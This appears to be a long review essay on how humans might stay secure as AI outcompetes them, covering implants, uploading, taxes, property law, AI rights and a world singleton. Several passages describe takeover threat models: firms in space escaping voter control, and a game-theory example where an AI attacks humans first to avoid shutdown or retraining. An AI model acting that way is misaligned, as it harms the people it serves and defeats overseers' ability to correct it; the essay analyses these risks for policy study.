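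So far, the best implants let a paralysed person use a computer about as fast as anyone else does. Musk's argument depends on implants becoming much faster, but the brain itself may limit their speed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Zheng and Meister compared activities from typing to playing video games and found that people process about 10 bits per second in all of them, even though their senses take in around a billion. They predicted that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about the same rate, and suggested that he could just use a telephone instead.

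Bostrom reached a similar conclusion. He doubted that brain–computer links would produce superintelligence, because surgery is risky, eyes and hands already move information well, and the brain is probably the bottleneck. He also thought it infeasible to download knowledge directly from one brain to another, since each brain represents concepts differently.

Even a slow brain-computer link can start a lot of work if an AI agent carries it out. In October 2026, a Neuralink patient who had lost his speech could think "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task, and an AI agent would do it on his computer. The company presented this as a first illustration of what a faster link would allow, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. This is a huge improvement for him, but people who can talk can already give tasks to an AI agent, and doing so silently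 would not make them much more competitive.

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) hopes to get around the bottleneck by reading thoughts that people have not yet put into words. Her new company, Conduit, is collecting brain data with equipment worn outside the skull. She imagines looking at a chart for ten seconds and feeling confused by its labels. Software would infer the complaint, and an agent would fix the chart. This could save the time people spend phrasing requests, but not the time they spend looking at the chart and understanding it.

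The industry is still small. Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people by September 2025 and 21 by late January 2026, and its 26th patient had his operation in May, according to Teslarati's *Police sergeant recounts his Neuralink journey with Elon Musk's brain chip*. Musk had announced high-volume production and fully automated surgery for 2026, as Newsmax's *Musk* (2025) reported, but patient numbers grew no faster in the spring than in the previous autumn. No regulator has approved the device for use outside trials.

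Altman's company, Merge Labs, launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. It wants to avoid implants in brain tissue by using molecules to connect with neurons and ultrasound to send and receive signals. According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), the founders are thinking "in decades rather than years". That schedule is sensible for neuroscience but much longer than the one Altman's other company, OpenAI, is following to build AI.

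### Uploading as a way to compete

An uploaded mind would have none of the limits of neurons. In principle, uploading is the only form of enhancement that would give a person most of a machine's advantages.

The scan would have to record every neuron and its connections, and probably the strength of each connection. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. The same year, another team mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, the data for an entire human brain would fill nearly two billion one-terabyte drives. Slicing the tissue also destroys the original brain.

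Computing power is a smaller problem. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) that simulating a human brain as a network of simplified neurons would take about 10^18 operations per second, which the largest supercomputers now exceed. A detailed simulation of each neuron's electrical behaviour would take about 10^22. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough to preserve a person.

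The harder problem is learning how the neurons behave, which a wiring diagram doesn't show. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, but the diagram alone has not been enough to reproduce the worm's behaviour. The fly work is more encouraging. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a simple simulation from the fly's wiring and correctly predicted which neurons would make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The simulation is still far from an upload of the fly, and even further from an upload of a person with memories.

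In the comments on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, one reader argued that emulation is closer than Benson-Tilsen assumed, citing a prediction market that gave it a 48% chance by 2039. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about distant events, because people prefer bets that pay out soon.

Even successful uploading might come too late, or might not help the person who was scanned. If AI reaches superintelligence first, an upload of a good accountant will enter a market where AI is already much better at accounting. And if a future scanner left the brain intact, the original accountant would be no more competitive than before and would also have to compete with her copy for her job.

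### Whether the human part would be worth keeping

Every plan for merging assumes that the human part will add something. If it does not, it becomes a hindrance. Suppose a trading program takes one second to decide and its human partner takes nine seconds to approve the decision. The pair makes 6 decisions a minute, while a rival program working alone makes 60. If both programs become ten times faster, the pair makes about 6.6 decisions a minute and the rival makes 600. As the program improves, the person holds it back more, unless her approval makes its decisions much better.

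Chess is the standard example of people improving on what a computer can do alone. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, promoted contests between teams of humans and computers. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who had computers of their own. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with computers could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

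For a few years this was good evidence that human-machine teams would beat machines alone, but chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs and have days to think about each move, nearly every top-level game ends in a draw. Human help was an advantage only briefly, while the programs were strong but still had weaknesses that people could spot.

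*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found a similar pattern in other tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed people. Combinations also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

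People who use a more capable AI don't necessarily perform as well as the AI does alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors who could consult it had access to better answers but often didn't use them. Training might fix some of that, but a doctor who always accepted GPT-4's answer would only match its score.

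One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion argued that human-AI teams have no upper limit, because an AI alone will always have gaps that a person can fill. Another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. The evidence on teams supports the first claim as long as the gaps exist, but a superintelligence would by definition have few of them.

People may want to stay in the system for reasons other than productivity, such as control. Experiments on teams use tasks with agreed measures of success, so they do not test whose goals a system serves. A chess player who always accepts the program's move still decides whether to play and which tournament to enter. Musk has suggested that a close link to the brain might help with controlling AI, and Bashkansky wants AI to be an extension of its user instead of a coworker she struggles to keep up with.

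A closer link probably wouldn't give people more control. In Bashkansky's own example, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day while making coffee, and the software starts an agent on a task she never asked for. That may be convenient, but she has made fewer of the decisions. Merge Labs also wants to send information into the brain, which could let an AI influence the person directing it.

The other reason is that someone might want to become more capable while remaining herself, even if a machine without her would be faster. On Kurzweil's figures, though, her biological part would eventually contribute about a millionth of the whole. She would have no economic reason to keep it and might give it up gradually, like Bostrom's outsourcers. If she kept it because it was hers, she would be at a disadvantage against systems with no human part, and would need protection from competition just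 as an unenhanced person does.

### What enhancement could cost

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that radical enhancement would destroy much of what it was meant to save. He defines radical enhancement as raising our abilities far beyond anything now possible for humans, and he has no objection to moderate improvements in health or memory. His main argument is that some experiences are valuable to us because of the kind of beings we are. A parent enjoys teaching her son to play chess because the game is hard for both of them. If she could see every possible line of play at a glance, she would have little reason to play.

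Agar has a separate argument against uploading, modelled on Pascal's wager. Searle may be right that a computer cannot be conscious, in which case a person who uploads herself by a destructive scan dies. If he is wrong, she gains abilities, but she could have had a long and good life without them, especially as medicine improves. Agar concludes that the gamble is irrational. The argument is persuasive for a healthy person in a safe world, but less so for someone who is dying or who expects machines to take her livelihood.

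Bostrom argued the opposite in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). Adults don't usually regret that they no longer enjoy a toddler's games, because growing up gave them better things to enjoy. Greatly enhanced people might feel the same about the things we enjoy now. The comparison is partly fair, but children grow into a way of life that many adults around them already value, while nobody can yet report what posthuman life is like. Agar's objection is strongest when competition forces people to enhance themselves, because someone who gives up what she values to keep her job has not chosen a better life.

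Parents could face that pressure soon after enhancement starts to work well. Gwern considers a technique in which doctors grow hundreds of eggs from a woman's cells, which might allow gains of up to two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points. He expects that even if only today's IVF patients used it, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions. Arithmetic supports this if those positions go to people with very high scores. Suppose 2% of children gain 30 points. An unenhanced child has about a 0.13% chance of an IQ above 145, while an enhanced child has about 16%. Enhanced children would then make up about 70% of those above 145.

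In a comment thread on *How to Make Superbabies*, one reader argued that enhanced people would still treat everyone else decently. People today accept that it is wrong to kill or sterilise those with severe intellectual disabilities, even though caring for them is expensive. But this consensus is recent. Under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, the United States and Sweden each sterilised tens of thousands of people, many of whom officials had classed as mentally deficient. People who would once have been classed that way are safer now because the laws changed, not because they became better able to compete.

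## Protecting humans through property, law and taxes

People who can't outperform machines or merge with them could still live well if they owned part of what the machines produce or had a legal claim to it. Retired people already live this way. Several writers have proposed extending this arrangement to everyone, but they all face the hard question of what would stop the machines, or the people who control them, from ending the payments.

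### Moravec's pension from birth

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected robots to match people's general competence by about 2040. Full automation would then interrupt the circulation of money, because firms would no longer pay wages for workers to spend. Money would pile up in the automated firms, and their warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford except shareholders, who can legally collect dividends indefinitely without working. Moravec didn't think everyone else would put up with serving a hereditary class of owners, and he expected them to use their votes to tax the firms.

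The money would reach people as a pension. Moravec suggested that the United States pay it through social security and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. He also described an alternative that James Albus, a government automation expert, had proposed in the early 1980s, which was to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Citizens would own this stock themselves rather than depend on the government to keep collecting and paying out money, but they could sell it and end up with nothing.

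The plan is affordable if automation makes the world as rich as Moravec expected. World output is now roughly $14,000 per person a year, so a 20% tax on it would pay everyone about $2,800 a year. If output grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, the same tax would pay $28,000, though rising land prices could reduce what that money buys.

Superhuman firms would have to keep obeying the tax laws. Moravec modelled them on today's corporations, which can own property and make contracts but have no right to life, since competition or a court can end them. Robots would not get the vote. He wanted to build the law into each firm's mind, where a powerful reasoning module would plan actions and much simpler modules would score the likely outcomes as good or bad. If the simpler modules contained all of corporate law, the firm would have no desire to cheat, though it might interpret a rule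 creatively until people adjusted the wording. To deal with the occasional rogue firm, Moravec added "police" clauses, which would make law-abiding firms withhold services from it or even attack it. Antitrust clauses would break up any firm that grew too large.

He also proposed limits on enhancement. People on Earth could improve their health, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted to become a robot of unlimited power would have to give up their vote, pension and police protection, accept a severance payment and move into space. This rule would spare people who stayed human from competing with neighbours who had become robots.

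Moravec himself identified the plan's main weakness. Firms would want to do large or dangerous research in space, where energy is plentiful and taxes are low. If a parent company on Earth went bankrupt, its research division would carry on without an owner, customers or taxes to pay. Its built-in laws would rarely apply to the situations it met, and they would weaken as it redesigned itself without direction from voters. Moravec expected these orphaned divisions to compete with one another and develop faster than anything in Earth's "tame economy".

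In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules for machines that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. Moravec agreed that it was unstable, and said that crafting the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. He also expected the machines in space to want Earth for themselves one day, and doubted that humanity would last long after that. He had suggested expanding the police clauses into a planetary defence, but by his own account the defenders would come from the slower of the two economies.

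The same thing could happen on Earth if nobody shut down a bankrupt firm's AI systems. Moravec's plan works only as long as someone accountable to voters controls every powerful machine, and even he expected this accountability to weaken. According to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), people own the robot corporations "only nominally" in his later book.

### Hanson's case for shared law

Moravec wanted to make machines that would enjoy obeying us. Hanson thinks what machines enjoy matters much less, provided they live under the same law as we do. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. People would want to know whether goods are cheap, whether they could find useful work, and whether they would be safe from thieves. Few would look up how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values.

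Hanson applies the same test to robots. While robots are only moderately capable, we should want them to be skilled and law-abiding, like good immigrants. Once they are vastly more capable than we are, our position will be like that of people choosing a country to retire to. We will have no skills to sell, so we will mainly need the robots to respect our property. He believes they will if the same law protects us and keeps the peace among them. In a very rich economy, even a modest "retirement income" should then buy a comfortable life.

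Property law could protect humans from superhuman machines much as it protects retirees today. Younger workers are stronger than retirees and could take their savings, but almost never do, partly out of affection and partly because the banks and courts that protect a retiree's savings also protect a young worker's house. If people seized one group's savings, every other owner would worry about losing their own property.

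But the comparison is weakened by the fact that young people have parents and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them personal reasons to protect retirees that no machine would share. Property law has also protected some groups much better than others. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court held that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. Settlers relied on the courts to protect their own titles while the United States took most of the continent from its earlier inhabitants. Machines could likewise honour contracts with one another and treat human property as a separate, weaker category. That would be harder if people and machines held the same kinds of property, such as shares in the same funds.

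One reader of Overcoming Bias asked why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law wouldn't also give them other good values. They presumably would try, but an advantage of Hanson's approach is that people with different values can agree on a law more easily than on what is right. Another reader argued that elites stopped cheating only when something prevented them, so the law would protect us only if there were many rival machines and no single one could seize power. This seems right, so Hanson's proposal depends on how power is distributed as well as on the law itself.

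### Bostrom's tax on the more efficient agents

Secure property doesn't stop more efficient agents from growing faster, so Bostrom proposed using taxes to counteract this. A government could try to prevent his Mindless Outsourcers scenario by banning minds from renting out their abilities, but it would then lose the work that outsourcing does best. He thought taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic agents would be more efficient.

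Suppose there are equal numbers of outsourcers and eudaemonic agents, and each outsourcer earns $120 for every $100 a eudaemonic agent earns. Taxing the outsourcers about 8.3% and giving the money to the eudaemonic agents leaves both with $110. If outsourcers earned ten times as much as eudaemonic agents, equalizing their incomes would require a 45% tax. In either case, agents would keep outsourcing any task where the gain was larger than the tax.

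Bostrom denied that this would be "helping the weak and unfit". Laws and customs already help determine which kinds of agent can spread, so a society partly chooses what counts as fit.

Bostrom gave three reasons to think that the market alone would not protect friendship and art, even if people who value them can pay for them. The first is that governments enforce property rights imperfectly, which allows the theft and unfair laws he warned about. Each side would steal from the other, but he expected the more productive side to gain more than it lost.

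His second reason is that values drift. If 1% of eudaemonic agents lost interest in such things each generation and nobody acquired it, only 37% would still have it after 100 generations. Bostrom suggested that agents who modify their own minds could make "safety pacts", which would let a trusted friend, or a copy of themselves, reverse any change they would not have approved beforehand. This might catch sudden changes, but a friend whose values were drifting in the same direction might not notice a gradual one.

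The third reason is the free-rider problem. Suppose a million people each value the long-term survival of eudaemonic life at $1,000, and a fund could secure it for $100 from each of them. Everyone would be better off if they all paid. But if one person's $100 raises the chance of success by only one in a million, contributing is worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she keeps the money. A government can solve this by making everyone pay. The free-rider problem applies more to the distant future than to the present, because someone who paints for pleasure benefits directly from the time she spends painting.

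The first reason also counts against Bostrom's proposed tax, because an agent powerful enough to corrupt property law could corrupt the tax code too. He thought the tax would last only under a single world authority, since countries without it would grow faster.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most serious objection to all these plans. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they would break down if they neglected people too badly. We tend to overlook the second reason because no society has ever done without human work and thought. If AI replaces the human work, both kinds of influence weaken, even if every AI system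 does exactly what its operator asks.

People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. Like Hendrycks, Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to push firms into handing decisions to AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, they will also stop training for it, which makes it more attractive to automate. Firms would produce for whoever had money, and people would have a smaller share of it. People might stay well off while most of the economy served purposes unrelated to them. Or suppliers of things that only humans need, such as food and medicine, might close because they could earn more by serving machines.

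Kulveit and colleagues treat cultural ideas as variants that compete to spread. Some help the people who hold them, and others are parasitic. Parasitic ideas could do only limited harm, because a belief that destroyed the communities that held it disappeared with them. AI removes this limit if it can create, spread and respond to ideas without people. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. With a few lines of prompting, models from other companies can now adopt the same personality. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

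States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need led governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a ruler can do. A government that relied on taxes from AI and used AI for policing would have less reason to listen to its citizens or fear them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the precedent of the "rentier state", which relies mainly on income such as oil revenue.

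They add that these systems can make one another worse. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their wealth to influence governments and public attitudes. Relying on one system to fix another can also backfire, and this point applies most directly to Moravec's pension. If the state taxes AI and supports everyone, it no longer needs its citizens' taxes, while they need its payments to live. Citizens then have to control the state instead of the economy, with less leverage than before.

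Moravec drew the opposite lesson from oil states, praising Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for sharing their new wealth widely within a single generation. They show that a government can be generous to citizens whose work it hardly needs. But those citizens have limited power over their rulers, and Moravec's plan depends on voters setting the taxes.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross has found that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments survive, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over long periods, found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But Norway still needs its people to work, and full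 automation would remove even that need.

Britain stopped conscripting young men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from the people it no longer conscripted. Rights can therefore outlast one of the needs that helped produce them, in this case the state's need for conscripts. It is much less clear that they would survive the loss of all those needs at once, which has never happened.

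Kulveit and colleagues suggest several responses, including progressive taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight of important decisions, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect measures that restrict AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more wealth a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing humans from gradually losing power.

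### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out society's reactions, which might slow it down. If people believe that AI is taking their jobs, they may organise against it, and that belief can matter more than the actual cause of the layoffs. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of those now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

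Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has long regulated markets and protected workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States leaves AI largely to the market. He expects these differences to produce different outcomes.

He is right that people will not simply watch. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion. They also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest. This is possible, but they don't show that resistance would fail before governments had such tools.

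The historical examples are less encouraging than Jedlička suggests. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the machines stayed in use. The Hollywood writers did win limits on the use of AI, but because the studios needed scripts. A strike has little force once a machine can do the strikers' work, and the same is true of a boycott once machines are the main customers. Jedlička's argument is therefore strongest for the years before full automation, when people can still disrupt the economy by refusing to take part. People who want lasting protections would need to demand them during those years.

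A country that protected its people might show others how to do it, or it might fall behind countries that protected theirs less. Kulveit and colleagues fear the second outcome and say their measures depend on international coordination to succeed.

### Private-law rights for AI

The proposals so far protect people by controlling or taxing machines. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest giving machines a reason to stay at peace with humans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that AIs should have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations do, because this would make humans safer. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can suffer.

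The argument starts from a situation in which humans and AIs have conflicting goals and neither side trusts the other. Humans can shut an AI down or retrain it, and a capable AI might disempower humans first. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Some invented payoffs illustrate this, with the AI's payoff listed first and the humans' second.

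| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans hold back, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI therefore attacks in both cases. Humans reason the same way, so each side gets 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

Now suppose the two sides can trade, and trade is worth 1 to each of them every year while peace lasts. At a discount rate of 5%, those gains are worth 20 today. Mutual peace is now worth 23 to each side, far more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Trade on this scale requires enforceable rights, because an AI has no reason to work for a payment that humans can refuse to make or take back. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be harmed needlessly, like the protection we give some animals, would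 barely change the incentives.

The rights do not guarantee peace in this example. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. But the rights make peace possible between parties that expect it to last, which is a large improvement.

The argument that trade favors peace weakens as machines get better, because the less a machine pays to replace an hour of human work, the less it gains from trading with people. In the example, peace beats attack only if trade is worth more than 0.1 a year to each side. That leaves Hanson's point that AIs might respect human property to protect the rules they rely on among themselves.

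AI property rights also bring back the problem of unequal growth, and Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI ownership among their possible remedies. But Salib and Goldstein want to prevent a violent conflict, and AIs that were banned from owning property would have less to lose from one. Taxing AI wealth might address both problems, as long as the tax was low enough that the AIs still preferred peace.

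### Sharing the world with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) considers what people should offer machines if they are conscious. It describes "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They might run on very little electricity, think thousands of times faster than we do, or feel more intense pleasure. A theory that only adds up well-being might then imply that all resources should go to the machines, leaving none for us.

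Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which, for example, super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find this almost as good as giving the machines everything. An ordinary person may also find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything for humans, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. If total output grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what the world produces today.

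In this deal, humans are completely outcompeted in relative terms but still live in luxury. It seems attractive if growth is that large and the machines honor the deal, but people with 0.01% of the world's resources could not force them to.

Political rights are harder to share than wealth. If every digital mind had a vote and could copy itself freely, one mind that doubled its numbers every day would have more votes than all of humanity after 33 days. For humans to keep any say, a government would have to limit copying or give new copies less than a full vote. Either rule would be unfair to minds with the same moral claims as ours.

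### Distributing capital and computing

Recent proposals often return to the choice between Moravec's pension and Albus's shares. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can fully replace workers, nothing will stop the wealth of the biggest savers from pulling ahead of everyone else's. They favour steeply progressive taxes on capital, which countries would have to coordinate because capital can move abroad.

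In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lee Lockwood examine what governments should tax. When wages shrink, a government can rely more on taxing what people buy. But if autonomous AI systems come to use most resources themselves, the government has to tax those systems directly. They compare this to harvesting. If AI wealth grows by 10% a year and the government takes 4%, the wealth still grows by roughly 6%, and annual revenue doubles about every 12 years. Taking more than 10% would raise more money at first, but the wealth would shrink and later revenue would fall.

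Some AI companies have also suggested ways to spread the gains. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policies that economists and others had proposed for different degrees of disruption, including taxes on AI use and national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Altman suggested in a podcast interview that year that everyone on Earth might receive a share of the world's AI computing capacity, to use, sell or pool with others. If that share were a fixed amount of computing, it would lose most of its value as computing became cheaper, whereas a fixed percentage would grow as total capacity grew.

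A stake may be no safer than a pension. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. In 2016 the state was short of money, and the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the cut the following year. The dividend legally depended on each year's budget, although Alaskans had come to think of it as theirs. Individually owned shares would be harder to take away, but a government could still tax them, and poor people might sell them early.

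Borders also complicate all these plans. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so a pension or a national fund in those countries would not help a clerk in Nairobi who lost their job to AI. Moravec expected small communities to set their own taxes, and thought any community that taxed too heavily would drive its robot firms elsewhere.

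## Protecting humans through a single world authority

Robot firms can't escape a tax by moving abroad if the same tax applies everywhere. This is the simplest reason for wanting a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that such a power could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. The United Nations is not a singleton, since it can't tax anyone and any of five countries can veto its use of force.

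Bostrom wrote that a singleton could be a democratic world state, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code. For example, everyone on Earth might find unlimited self-copying so shameful that they shunned anyone who tried it and raised their children to do the same. That rule would hold everywhere without a president or a police force. Bostrom noted that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

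### Bostrom's argument

His case for a singleton, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, runs as follows:

1. Selection may by default disfavour eudaemonic agents, who devote resources to love, play and art.
2. Nobody can prevent all of their more efficient rivals from arising.
3. Eudaemonic agents will therefore last only if someone changes the conditions of success in their favour.
4. Changing those conditions costs productivity.
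5. Any power that has rivals and bears this cost will fall behind them.
6. Therefore only a singleton can protect eudaemonic agents in the long run.

The first premise is only about what may happen, so the conclusion is conditional too. If selection favours agents like us, or doesn't affect them, the argument provides no reason to want a singleton.

The second premise is stronger than it looks. Bostrom thought advanced technology could stop accidental mutations, since an upload could check a copy of itself for errors before running it. But minds also change as they grow and learn, and nobody could foresee every result of combining parts of different minds. Preventing all dangerous types would mean banning enhancement and experiment, and Bostrom found such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. Even with such a ban, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure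 if they could. He saw no way to remove them from the population that was both practical and ethical.

The remaining option is to let such agents exist but stop them from taking over, for instance with the taxes and subsidies Bostrom proposed. He thought many of them would need no restraint because they would be harmless or even useful.

The fourth premise is true almost by definition, because a policy that maximised output would spread through competition without needing protection. But it doesn't establish how much output would be lost, and the next premise depends heavily on that.

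### Two blocs

Suppose two blocs of countries start out equal. One cares only about growth and grows by 5% a year, while the other protects its eudaemonic agents and grows by 4%. After a century the first bloc is 2.6 times as large as the second. If machines raised these rates to 50% and 40%, the same gap would open in about 14 years.

| How many times larger the rival is | Years at 5% and 4% | Years at 50% and 40% |
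|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 100 | 14 |
| 10 | 241 | 33 |
| 100 | 481 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 722 | 100 |

The protective bloc could fall behind a rival economically without being conquered. If the rival spends 3% of its output on arms, a bloc 2.6 times smaller can match it by spending 7.8% of its own. Once the rival is ten times larger, the smaller bloc would have to spend 30%, which would slow its growth even further. But a defender doesn't always need to match an attacker. North Korea deters the United States, whose economy is roughly a thousand times larger, because a handful of nuclear weapons can do unacceptable damage. By that standard, the protective bloc could be safe for a century even at the faster growth rates.

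This works only while cheap weapons remain a threat to a rich opponent. A bloc with a thousand times the resources would probably also have better technology, and might learn to intercept the missiles or disable the computers that launch them. Nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage between superintelligent powers, so it is uncertain whether the fifth premise holds for survival. It is more likely to hold for unowned territory, such as the rest of the solar system, because the faster-growing bloc would reach most of it first.

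Bostrom added that the damage could start long before any conquest, because a protective bloc that expected to fall behind might cut back its protections in advance. Taxes on company profits may have fallen for a similar reason. The average rate worldwide has dropped from about 40% in 1980 to under 25%, and a common explanation is that governments feared losing firms to countries that charged less.

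The strongest reply to the fifth premise is that protecting humans might slow growth very little. In the faster example, the protective bloc gives up a fifth of its growth. It could instead divert only 0.01% of what it would otherwise reinvest, the share that humans received in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise with digital minds. If growth fell in proportion, the bloc would grow by 49.995% a year instead of 50%, and its rival would take about 29,000 years to become 2.6 times as large. In an economy where machines have made everyone enormously rich, keeping several billion people in comfort might cost no more than this. Bostrom needed a singleton partly because he wanted eudaemonic agents to have as much as possible, and that need is much weaker for people who would settle for a tiny share of a vast economy.

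### Treaties and the temptation to cheat

The two blocs could also agree to protect their people and accept growth of 4%. Neither would then fall behind the other, but each could gain by breaking the agreement.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described this temptation in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In his example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each makes $1,000 a month before the cost of pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out all their profits. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If everyone installs one, everyone makes $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off makes $999, while the others make $699. The others have the same incentive, and if they all switch their filters off, everyone makes nothing again.

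Alexander called this kind of competition Moloch, after the devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He thought it would eventually destroy everything people value that doesn't help them compete. A single well-run country could not resist it, because it would still face foreign armies, ideas and firms. His solution was a "Gardener", a superintelligence that would rule the universe and optimise it for human values.

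This is Bostrom's conclusion in more dramatic language, and the lake example doesn't quite support it. A contract that fined anyone $400 a month for switching off a filter would solve the farmers' problem, and so would an inspector with authority over that lake alone. Countries have made similar arrangements. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, and every UN member eventually joined. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

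A treaty to protect people would have to make cheating easy to detect and unprofitable. The global minimum tax that more than 130 countries agreed to in 2021 shows how a treaty might make cheating unprofitable. If a country taxes a large multinational's profits at less than 15%, other countries may collect the difference, so the company gains little by moving its profits there. But in 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies from much of the scheme after the United States objected. A treaty like this can survive defection by small countries more easily than the strongest power's refusal to take part.

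Rapid growth would make detection more urgent. If a bloc secretly dropped its protections and inspectors took five years to catch it, the bloc would gain 5% on the others at the slower growth rates in the example and 41% at the faster ones.

Bostrom could reply that an agreement nobody can leave or cheat on would already be a singleton. That is correct by his definition, and he wanted to create such an alliance without first fighting a war. How reliable the protection has to be depends on how long it is needed. Someone who wants people to be safe for the next few generations might accept a treaty that fails once a century, especially if it could be repaired, but someone who wants eudaemonic life to last for millions of years can't.

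Bostrom suggested that a singleton might come about through better surveillance and lie detection, deliberate political initiatives, or disasters that showed the drawbacks of a divided world. He also saw a long historical trend towards larger political units, with a singleton as its logical end. That trend is less clear than he suggested. Empires have also broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193 largely because colonies became independent and federations split into separate countries.

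### A machine beneath everything

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already described a singleton run by a machine. He called it the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who looks after a shared computer. A friendly superintelligence would become the operating system of the solar system, and every action would pass through it, much as a program has to go through the operating system to open a file. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

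Everyone alive at the time would receive the same offer to become an upload and own an equal share of the solar system, which was about one six-billionth in 2001. Excluding the Sun, each share would have about 40 times the mass of Phobos, the larger moon of Mars. People could refuse, or stay on Earth for a while to think about it. Their wealth would not affect the offer, since a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology would have no use for money.

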